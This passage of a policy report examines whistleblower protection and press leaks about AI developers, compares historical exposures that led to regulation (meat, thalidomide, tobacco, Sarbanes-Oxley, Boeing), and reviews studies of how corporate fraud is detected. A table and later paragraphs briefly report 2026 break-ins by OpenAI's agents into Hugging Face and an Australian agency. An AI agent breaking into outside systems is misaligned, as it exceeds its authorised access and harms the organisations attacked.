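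In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as covering audits and transparency reports. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) includes incident reporting and independent audits in its list of main requirements, but not whistleblower protection. The list is short, so the bill could still contain such protection.

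None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

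### Talking to a journalist

The European directive is the only rule in the table that protects someone who goes to the press. To be protected, the person must normally have reported to an authority first and waited, usually three months, without seeing appropriate action. They can go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

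British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, has a similar structure. It covers disclosures about dangers to health and safety even where nobody has broken the law. It can also protect a disclosure to a newspaper if the worker acted reasonably and not for personal gain, and had already told the employer or had good reason to fear retaliation for doing so.

American employees have much less protection when they talk to the press. SB 53 and Grassley's bill do not cover reports made to journalists. A federal trade-secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to people who disclose one to a journalist. Labour law protects most non-managers who talk to the press together about their pay or working conditions, but it would rarely cover a complaint that a model is dangerous.

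The employees who told the Washington Post about GPT-4o's tests, or Axios about unreleased models, probably had no whistleblower protection for doing so, even if everything they said was true. They had good reason to ask for anonymity. A current employee who is caught can lose a salary, unvested shares and perhaps a career in a small industry. A foreign researcher on a common type of American work visa who is dismissed also has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country.

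### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI developers have real secrets to protect. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may fit into a few paragraphs, and a competitor who read them could save most of that money. Details of a security hole are dangerous until someone fixes it, and a test report on biological weapons could help someone trying to make them. An employee who wants to warn the public may not be able to judge which details are harmless.

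OpenAI's main public argument was that its work depended on "a high degree of trust", a phrase ABC News quoted from the company's statement on the three researchers. This is a serious argument even for someone who cares only about safety, because staff who expect their messages to reach a newspaper may stop writing down the doubts that investigators later need. Ilya Sutskever, for example, sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks.

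The dismissed researchers provide some of the best evidence for the companies' side. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information, which drew on a leak, had undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree to limit the development of models that people can't monitor. Balesni's work also required him to talk to people outside the company, and an employer can reasonably want strict rules about what staff may tell outsiders.

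The weakness in this case is that the company decides what is confidential. It can use the same rule to protect a training method and to hide a skipped test, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is doing. The Right to Warn signers accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, and asked to publish confidential information about risks only after other channels had failed. Companies could reasonably object that this would let an angry employee decide when a channel had failed. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by amending SB 53 to let employees also tell independent evaluators who are bound to secrecy. An employee could then show the evidence to an outside expert without giving it to competitors or the press.

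## Exposures that led to regulation in other industries

Popular histories often credit a reporter or an insider with bringing about American food inspection, drug testing and aircraft safety rules. If these histories are right, leaks about AI developers could lead to laws that do far more than the leaks. In five well-known cases, the exposure and the law have clear dates.

| Industry | Exposure | Official step in between | Law | Time from exposure to law |
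|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | *The Jungle*, February 1906 | Neill-Reynolds report, June 1906 | Meat Inspection Act and Food and Drugs Act, 30 June 1906 | About four months |
| Medicines | Washington Post on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Senate hearing, 1 August 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 10 October 1962 | 87 days |
| Tobacco | Brown & Williamson papers, from May 1994 | Food and Drug Administration inquiry and 1996 rule | Tobacco Control Act, June 2009 | 15 years |
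| Accounting | Enron, autumn 2001; WorldCom, 25 June 2002 | Congressional hearings from December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | Nine months from Enron, 35 days from WorldCom |
| Aviation | Seattle Times on the Boeing 737 MAX, 17 March 2019 | House inquiry, March 2019 to September 2020 | Aircraft certification law, 27 December 2020 | 21 months |

### *The Jungle* and the food laws

Upton Sinclair, a young socialist, went to Chicago in 1904 to write a novel about the mistreatment of slaughterhouse workers, but readers cared more about his descriptions of the meat. Wade (1991) argues in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* that his research was thin. Sinclair told an interviewer that he had visited the plants only three times, once on an ordinary guided tour, and that he knew about the fertiliser works from a man he met in a bar.

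President Theodore Roosevelt first asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate. Its committee visited 21 plants and found good and bad conditions, sometimes in the same room. It called Sinclair's story of poisoned rats going into the meat a "deliberate misrepresentation of fact". The department had a reason to play down the problems, since Sinclair had accused its inspectors of taking bribes.

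Roosevelt wanted a clearer answer and sent two more men, Charles Neill and James Reynolds. They found dirty floors and workbenches, poor ventilation and unsanitary toilets. They didn't mention rats and thought workers handled fresh meat fairly cleanly. Reynolds told a House committee that they had tried to verify certain statements but "found it impossible to do so".

Wade is a severe critic of Sinclair and tends to give the meatpackers the benefit of the doubt, but even in her account the inspectors confirmed enough dirt in the canning and preserving rooms to justify wider inspection. Sinclair's book got the public's attention, but Congress acted on a much milder report.

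Sinclair also came late to a long campaign. The first pure food bill reached Congress in 1879. The Senate passed the 1906 version by 63 votes to 4 on 21 February, within days of the novel going on sale, but the bill then stalled in the House, according to EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act*. Sinclair probably did a good deal to revive the bill but had little influence on the Senate vote.

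The meatpackers accepted the inspection bill for commercial reasons. Germany and France banned American meat, and Britain stopped importing American canned meat, as Klein recounts on History.com. The packers were already losing contracts, and Roosevelt, who had published a summary of the Neill-Reynolds findings, was threatening to release the rest.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. By July 1962 it had been off the German and British markets for eight months, but most Americans had never heard of the danger, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* That month Morton Mintz reported in the Washington Post that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it for sale in the United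 States.

Mintz later wrote in Nieman Reports that the tip came from an aide to Senator Estes Kefauver, who wanted manufacturers to prove through controlled trials that a drug was both safe and effective. A few weeks earlier, Kefauver's opponents had gutted his bill at a meeting he knew nothing about, so the aide had a motive to help revive it. That motive didn't make the story less reliable, because Kelsey confirmed it in an interview and the FDA had the application on file.

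The Senate hearing 17 days later revealed that the American licensee had given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" pills and that ten American babies had been born with malformed limbs. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, according to the FDA.

Mintz wrote that his story "transformed Capitol Hill". He is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but the timing supports his claim, because Kefauver had been losing for years and had lost again just weeks before the story.

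The law's contents came almost entirely from Kefauver's bill. The existing rules had already kept thalidomide from being approved, and a requirement that drugs work would not have stopped a sedative that did sedate people. Congress left out only Kefauver's proposals to lower drug prices, which the industry hated most and which the birth defects gave legislators no particular reason to fight for.

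### The Brown & Williamson papers and Jeffrey Wigand

Merrell Williams copied thousands of pages of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson's confidential papers at a law office in Louisville, according to Muckraker Farm's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), a repost of a Vanity Fair article. In May 1994, an anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco (University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers*). The New York Times published long stories based on the papers Williams copied in June 1994. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the first scientific article about the papers, appeared in July 1995.

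Jeffrey Wigand had been head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (Wigand, 2007) describes a secrecy agreement that resembles OpenAI's exit papers. After dismissing him, the company sued him for telling a colleague his salary and stopped his severance pay and health insurance. It restored them when he signed a much stricter agreement, but offered him nothing new in return. His daughter was seriously ill, and he felt he had no choice.

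From May 1994, Wigand secretly taught FDA staff about cigarette design and helped them understand documents they already had. CBS recorded an interview with him in 1995 but cancelled the broadcast after Brown & Williamson threatened to sue. The network aired his story on 4 February 1996, and the transcript is in the Congressional Record (1996).

The FDA's interest in tobacco did not begin with either man. David Kessler, its commissioner at the time, joined the agency in late 1990. In *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler*, Kessler (2004) testified that a staff member suggested regulating tobacco several months later, and that he "looked at him as if he were crazy". The law treated nicotine as a drug only if the companies *intended* it to affect the body. Chemists could measure the nicotine in a cigarette, but the FDA needed people and documents from inside the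 industry to establish intent. Reuters similarly needed a leak to show that Meta had approved its chatbots' behaviour towards children.

The FDA issued its rule in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2000 because Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in June 2009, in a law that also put the 1996 limits on marketing to young people into effect. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the law as a compromise with Philip Morris, which had planned for such a law for more than a decade and, as market leader, stood to gain from rules that preserved the status quo. Glantz, who had received the leaked papers, campaigned against the industry, but the article cites Philip Morris's own planning documents.

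The papers had a faster effect in the courts. *The move to open* recounts how lawyers used them in the states' lawsuits against the four largest cigarette makers, which ended in a settlement with 46 states in November 1998. A court could act on proof of deceit without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Sherron Watkins, a vice president, had warned the chairman about the accounts that August, but the public learned of her memo only in January 2002, when congressional investigators released it. The memo was good evidence of what the chairman had been told, but it did not cause the company's collapse.

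An internal auditor uncovered the fraud at WorldCom, a telecommunications company. The auditor raised the alarm in the spring of 2002, and the company announced the problem on 25 June, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy within a month, and its shareholders lost more than $180 billion.

By then Congress had two bills to choose from. The House had passed a mild one in April by 334 votes to 90, and the SEC Historical Society argues that Enron alone would have led to something like it. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a tougher bill, which his committee approved by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June, according to his statement in the Congressional Record (2002). The bill therefore had some Republican support a week before WorldCom's announcement. But WorldCom probably explains why nobody in the Senate voted against the final text, which passed by 99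 votes to 0 on 25 July (Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*).

Some of the main ideas in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act predated it. Arthur Levitt, a former head of the SEC, had tried to restrict the consulting work that auditors do for the companies they audit. Romano (2005) reports in *Quack Corporate Governance* that Congress had sided with the accountants against him less than two years before the law passed. In 2002 the accountants lost their influence, share prices fell by more than a third in a year, and an election was approaching. Romano cites the legal historian Stuart Banner's finding that most major new securities regulation in the United States and Britain has followed a stock market crash.

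Romano thinks the result was a bad law. She found that legislators barely discussed several of its corporate governance rules, and that most research suggested those rules would not help investors. Her judgement of the rules is open to dispute, but her account of the process is well documented. A scandal makes it easier to pass whatever bill is available, and legislators in a hurry may not ask whether that bill would have prevented the scandal.

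### The Boeing 737 MAX

The first of two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018, killed 189 people in Indonesia. About a week later, Boeing told airlines that a new flight-control system seemed to have gone wrong. Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times then asked his long-standing sources at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how regulators had approved the system.

An engineer told Gates that Boeing had given the FAA the wrong figure for how far the system could move the plane's tail. Gates did not publish this until he had seen the document containing the figure, which took months. A source met him in secret and showed him the relevant part, he said in the Pulitzer Prizes' *'Former Boeing People' and Readers 'Were Universally Angry'*. The document gave a limit of 0.6 units, but Boeing had said after the crash that the system could move the tail 2.4 units, four times as far. Boeing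 had increased the limit late in development without updating the document, and most people in the FAA's certification office didn't know about the change.

Gates sent his findings to Boeing on 6 March 2019. Four days later a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The newspaper published the story on 17 March, and Boeing did not question any of its details.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began an inquiry within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. It obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers, according to its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, but both parties supported the law that followed, which President Trump signed on 27 December 2020. The law strengthened the FAA's oversight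 of manufacturers and added whistleblower protections, as Shepardson (2020) reported in *FAA to reform new airplane safety approvals after 737 MAX crashes*.

The law partly corrected Congress's own policy. Congress had encouraged the FAA to let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Gates and his sources explained why that had been dangerous, but Congress reconsidered it because 346 people had died. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, thanked the victims' families for keeping attention on the issue (Senate Commerce Committee, *Comprehensive Aircraft Certification Reform Legislation Advances to President’s Desk*).

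### Madoff and the warnings that regulators ignored

Harry Markopolos investigated Bernard Madoff as an outsider. His employer, a Boston investment firm, wanted him to match Madoff's remarkably steady returns, and he concluded that no honest fund could do it. He first took his analysis to the SEC in 2000 and kept trying for years. A memo he sent in 2005, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more options contracts than existed. Two financial publications had also raised doubts about Madoff in 2001.

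The SEC opened an inquiry into Madoff in 2006, caught him giving misleading answers, and closed the case without finding the fraud. He confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to ask for billions of dollars that he didn't have. The SEC's inspector general concluded in 2009 that the staff had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

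Fraud was already illegal, so when Harry Markopolos reported Bernard Madoff to the SEC, he only needed the agency to enforce existing law. His evidence was easy to check, and the SEC could demand records. But Madoff's clients were still receiving statements that showed a profit, so no angry victims were pressing the SEC to investigate harder. In 2010, after Madoff's clients had lost their money, Congress created rewards for people who report securities violations to the SEC.

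Visible victims aren't always enough to prompt action either. In 2001 David Willman of the Los Angeles Times won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on dangerous drugs the FDA had approved too readily. Seven of them had caused more than 1,000 deaths. According to Mintz, House leaders had no interest in investigating, and the chairman of the responsible committee had taken more than $218,000 in campaign contributions from the drug industry over 15 years.

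### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. Some of the research suggested that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook said reporters had misrepresented the findings but did not deny that the documents were real.

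Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Senators of both parties praised her, but they had no widely supported bill ready. Two of them introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Congress has passed no law comparable to those in Britain and the European Union.

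In Europe, Haugen spoke to legislators who were already considering draft laws. The British government had published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, five months before she gave evidence to the parliamentary committee examining it. The bill became law in October 2023. The European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020. She addressed the European Parliament in November 2021, and negotiators agreed on the law in April 2022.

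Haugen probably made it harder for legislators to weaken the bills. That effect is real but much smaller than bringing about a law, and it would be wrong to credit her with either one. The Commission's original proposal already required the largest platforms to assess their risks and give researchers access to data, two measures she supported. In Britain she objected that the draft left out paid advertising, and ministers later added a duty to tackle fraudulent advertisements, but consumer groups had been asking for that before she became involved.

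### When exposure leads to law

The five successful cases suggest that exposures lead to laws much faster when a bill has already been drafted. This was true of the drug and accounting laws, which followed Mintz's story and WorldCom's announcement within three months, and of the long-delayed food bill, which passed about four months after *The Jungle* appeared. Congress took 21 months to pass the aircraft law, which it had to write largely from scratch, and 15 years to pass the tobacco law.

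Official confirmation matters too, as an earlier meat industry scandal illustrates. After the Spanish-American War of 1898, General Nelson Miles accused the Chicago packers of supplying American troops with "embalmed beef". Two official inquiries rejected his charges, and Congress passed no new inspection law. When Sinclair attacked the same companies a few years later, Roosevelt's second pair of inspectors confirmed part of what he wrote. The comparison is rough, because many readers still believed Miles and were therefore more willing to believe Sinclair.

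The number of victims seems to matter less than whether legislators can picture them. Smoking killed several hundred thousand Americans a year in the 1990s, yet tobacco took the longest to regulate. Mintz's account mentions ten American babies. In 1906, nobody could name a person Chicago's canned meat had killed, but almost every voter ate meat.

Investigators also need the power to compel documents and must be willing to use it. The House committee had the power and used it in the Boeing case, while the SEC had it but was unwilling to use it in the Madoff case. In at least three of the five cases, the industry's opposition weakened before the law passed. The meatpackers were losing exports, the accountants had lost their allies, and Philip Morris had decided it could accept regulation.

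These conclusions come from a biased sample. Anyone who starts with a famous law and looks backwards will usually find an exposure before it. Even if a bill was ready in four out of five successful cases, that would mean little if a bill was also ready in four out of five failures, and most failures are too obscure for anyone to count. In one that Mintz mentions in passing, the Saturday Review began reporting on abuses in drug marketing in 1959, but only two newspapers were willing to spread its findings. The record of the famous cases is also skewed, because much of what is known about the thalidomide and Boeing stories comes from the reporters who wrote them.

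### How far the AI cases meet these conditions

The exposures about AI developers differ widely on all four conditions.

| Exposure | Confirmed by an official body? | Identifiable victims? | Bill ready? | Power to compel documents used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | No, but OpenAI confirmed them | Former staff | Not at federal level | Not publicly known |
| Shortened safety tests, 2024–25 | No | None known | California had bills on testing and safety frameworks | No |
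| Computing power for safety research, 2024–26 | No | None known | No | No, senators only asked |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | No, but Meta confirmed them | Children | Yes, in California | Yes, by the Federal Trade Commission |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Yes, by the Australian government for one of them | Hugging Face and an Australian agency | Several, in Congress | Yes, by California's attorney general |

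The reports on testing and computing power are in the weakest position because they concern precautions that OpenAI allegedly skipped, and no known accident resulted. Markopolos faced the same difficulty before 2008, and the Midas Project faces it with its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Like Markopolos, it worked from what outsiders could see and depends on an authority with the power to investigate.

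The leak of Meta's chatbot rules comes closest to the historical pattern and is the most likely to have influenced an AI law. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Among other things, operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are children. TechCrunch described the law as partly a response to the leaked document.

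But the bill's sponsors had introduced it in January, more than six months before Reuters published the rules. TechCrunch also reported that the bill gained momentum from the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. Legislators already knew of a death when the rules leaked. The leak may have won votes or discouraged amendments, as Haugen's evidence may have done in London, but California would quite possibly have passed the law without it.

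The evidence that an exposure led to SB 53 is weaker. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had proposed a broader AI safety bill in February 2024, three months before Vox published OpenAI's exit papers. Newsom vetoed that bill in September. When Wiener introduced SB 53 early the next year, it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. By then the exit agreements and the *Right to Warn* letter had made whistleblower protection an obvious subject for a bill. Wiener added the requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents that summer.

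SB 53, as enacted, forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. But OpenAI's exit papers already allowed such reports, so the act would have left the restrictions on speech that Vox exposed largely in place. If the leak did inspire that part of the act, legislators solved a related problem instead of the one it exposed, much as Congress did after thalidomide.

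The EU's AI Act could not have come from any of these exposures, because negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, five months before the first leaked contracts appeared. The connection is clearer in Washington, though no law has resulted. Senator Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill after his office received the letter about OpenAI's contracts.

The break-ins of 2026 meet more of the conditions than the earlier OpenAI stories do. California's lawsuit may also let the state obtain internal records through discovery. The Hugging Face break-in revealed a specific gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Newsom's proposal for wider incident reporting could close that gap if the legislature turns it into a bill.

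## Statistical studies of how corporate wrongdoing is detected

To find out how often reporters or insiders expose a company, economists collect every case that meets fixed criteria and trace how each one came to light. People remember famous cases such as thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX partly because laws followed, so those cases can't show how often this happens. Most of the economists' research concerns accounting and securities fraud in the United States, where lawsuits and enforcement actions leave a usable record.

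### Who exposed 216 frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 securities class actions, which are lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group, usually after a share price drops. Of these, 501 involved American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and a few other kinds, which left 216. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the exposure.

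In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
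| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but no group exposed even a fifth of them. Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check company accounts, together exposed about as many as employees did. Dyck and colleagues explain this mainly by who has access to evidence and who gains from exposing fraud. Employees come across evidence at work, while a journalist has to look for it and gains little from exposing a small company.

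Some of the categories in the table are less certain than they look. Dyck and colleagues attributed 22 cases to short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall. Short sellers rarely announce themselves, and in 17 of those cases their role was inferred from unusually heavy betting before the news broke. They might have been acting on a rumour that somebody else had started.

The study credits the media with an exposure only if the story attributes its information to nobody else, so a story based on an anonymous employee counts as the employee's. The Washington Post's report on GPT-4o's week of tests would therefore count as exposure by employees. If a reporter completely hid a tip from an employee, the media would still be credited, so the true share for employees is probably higher than 17%.

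The companies settled these lawsuits, usually without admitting wrongdoing, so all 216 frauds are alleged. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody found and those that a board stopped before the public heard of them.

### How much the press finds for itself

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, started with frauds that the SEC had confirmed and looked for earlier press reports. CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007) reports that he searched nearly 8,000 publications for coverage of 263 cases from 1987 to 2002, and that in 75 cases (29%) the press had alleged wrongdoing before the company or the SEC announced anything.

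Most of those 75 stories relayed an analyst's research or the contents of a lawsuit. Original reporting, based largely on non-public sources, accounted for just over 10% of the 263 cases. The difference also showed in share prices, which fell by an average of 12.6% when a story contained new information and hardly moved when it repeated old information. The share of cases credited to original reporting is close to the 13% that Dyck and colleagues credit to the media, even though the two studies used different samples and definitions.

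Miller's sample may overstate how well the press detects fraud. According to CJR, an SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. If so, some frauds are in the sample only because a newspaper wrote about them. The study also leaves out stories that accused honest companies, so it can't measure how often the press was wrong.

Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, wrote five of the 75 stories, and no other reporter in the study had more than one. In one case he noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices, rang the number and reached a company that was publicly reporting strong results. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, daily newspapers exposed 11 frauds, 10 of them in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times.

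When so few outlets expose wrongdoing, their choice of subject can determine which companies get into trouble. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) tested this on stock option backdating, in which a company pretends it granted options to executives on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. Shareholders were more likely to sue companies the Wall Street Journal named than others that looked just as likely to have backdated options. They were also more likely to sue companies the newspaper discussed at length than those it mentioned briefly. Lawyers seem to have relied on the newspaper's judgement of who had done wrong, so a count of lawsuits would partly measure press coverage.

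### What happens when a local newspaper closes

A newspaper can also deter wrongdoing if managers think it might report on them. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) looked for this effect by studying how companies behaved after their local paper shut down.

One study used a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies, covering matters such as workplace safety, pollution and fraud. Its sample contained 26,450 violations at 10,647 plants, shops and offices of listed companies between 2000 and 2017. According to Nieman Reports, 33 newspapers closed, affecting 45 counties.

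Violations might have risen anyway, so the researchers compared the change at sites that lost a newspaper with the change over the same period at sites that did not. If violations rose by 3% at sites that lost a newspaper and 2% at the others, the researchers would attribute one percentage point to the closure. By this method, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% in the three years after a closure.

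Local economic decline could both close a newspaper and lead companies to lower their standards, which would produce the same pattern. Heese and colleagues offer good evidence against this explanation. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper before the closure, and at sites owned by large or heavily covered companies, even though less prominent companies in the same county faced the same local economy. They also found more misconduct after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers.

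The number of violations rose by only 1.1%, so the case for a large effect depends on the penalties. Both figures include only violations that an agency caught. If newspapers also help agencies catch violations, a closure would hide some of the increase. Toxic emissions are a useful check because companies must report them even when they are legal, and they rose by almost 20%, according to Nieman Reports.

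### Estimating the fraud that nobody sees

All these studies start with wrongdoing that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) tries to estimate how much goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Reporters, short sellers and the clients' own directors were suspicious too. Companies with other auditors received less of this scrutiny.

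Suppose that the same share of companies, *f*, was committing fraud in both groups. Among companies with other auditors, fraud comes to light at the normal detection rate, *d*, so the public learns of fraud at a share *f* × *d* of them. Among Andersen's former clients the detection rate is higher. Call it *a*, so that the public learns of fraud at a share *f* × *a*. Nobody knows *f*, but it cancels out when one observed share is divided by the other:

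(*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *a*) = *d* / *a*

If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, *a* equals 1 and the ratio is *d*. For example, if fraud comes to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate is one third.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They measured misconduct in four ways, counting cases that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

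| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that came to light through an auditor | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, except clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud in class actions | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement actions | 59 | 0.52 |

They prefer the estimate that combines the top two rows, a detection rate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), because new auditors were best placed to find problems in the accounts. A new auditor would have had little chance of discovering, say, that the auction house Sotheby's was fixing prices with a competitor, which appears in their data as securities fraud because it misled shareholders.

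The extra scrutiny probably did not expose all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. If it exposed only 80%, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The estimate of one third is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate, and there is at least as much hidden fraud as it implies.

That holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. If they were, the method would overstate hidden fraud elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the main comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. But the ratio for class actions was still 0.63, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

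A bigger weakness is that most of the cases behind the preferred figure are corrections to accounts, which companies often make because of honest mistakes. The *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, explains why they did not use such corrections to identify fraud. It cites an SEC official who attributed well over half of the errors behind them to ordinary record-keeping problems or "simple misapplications of the accounting standards". The later study removed clerical errors but kept misapplied standards. One third is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often serious accounting problems come to light, but a less reliable one for deliberate fraud. The class actions, which are closer to what most people mean by fraud, suggest that nearly half comes to light.

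### Using the detection rate

Anyone who knows the detection rate can estimate the total from the cases that became public:

true cases = observed cases / detection rate

If 20 cases are public and the detection rate is one third, the total number is 20 ÷ ⅓ = 60, and 40 cases remain hidden. The confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45 for the detection rate gives a total between 44 and 83.

Dyck and colleagues applied the formula to large listed companies between 1998 and 2005. In an average year, about 3.4% were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by one third gives about 10%, while dividing it by the class-action rate of 0.47 would give about 7%.

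Other methods give very different estimates. One statistical model that Dyck and colleagues cite estimates that only 6% of manipulated accounts are detected and that 73% of chief executives manipulate accounts. It uses a much broader definition of misconduct, and detection rates depend heavily on what the researcher counts. They also vary with company size. For class actions, the estimated rate was 0.47 at large companies and 0.29 at smaller ones, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a company with little money.

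### Do protection and rewards bring insiders forward?

Dyck and colleagues (2010) also found that in 82% of the cases where an employee whistleblower's name was public, the person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or ended up with a much reduced job. This figure comes from only 17 cases, and not all of these outcomes were retaliation. One whistleblower, a HealthSouth vice president, received a 27-month prison sentence for his own part in the fraud. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 10 of all 27 employee cases (37%), although the figure is 45% in the study's introduction.

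The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies legal protection from retaliation, but it doesn't seem to have brought more of them forward. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18%) that ended before the act and 5 of 38 (13%) that ended after it. The fall could be chance, since the numbers are so small. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, after auditors had come to face a greater risk of liability and the act had made them answerable to independent directors.

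One reason may be that employees rarely won under the new law. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined retaliation complaints from its first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. Officials rejected many complaints on narrow legal grounds, such as that the law didn't cover the employer, so the low success rate doesn't mean most complaints were false.

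Paying employees who expose fraud seems to work better than protecting them from retaliation. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, and employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds in the study (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. Three settled cases in the study brought rewards, two of $35 million and one of $70 million, though such cases could take five to ten years.

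Health care has a smaller share of weak lawsuits than other industries. If rewards encouraged false accusations, as critics often object, its share should be larger. Dyck and colleagues give 37% for health care and 58% elsewhere. Their own counts (13 of 30) put the health care figure at 43%, which is still lower. Thirty lawsuits are too few to settle the question, and health care may differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards.

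The SEC's award programme, which Congress created in 2010, extended the idea to securities law. It pays 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, and had awarded more than $2 billion by the end of the agency's 2024 financial year. In that year it received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 individuals. Most tips therefore lead to no payment, possibly because they are wrong, too vague, or about misconduct the SEC does not pursue.

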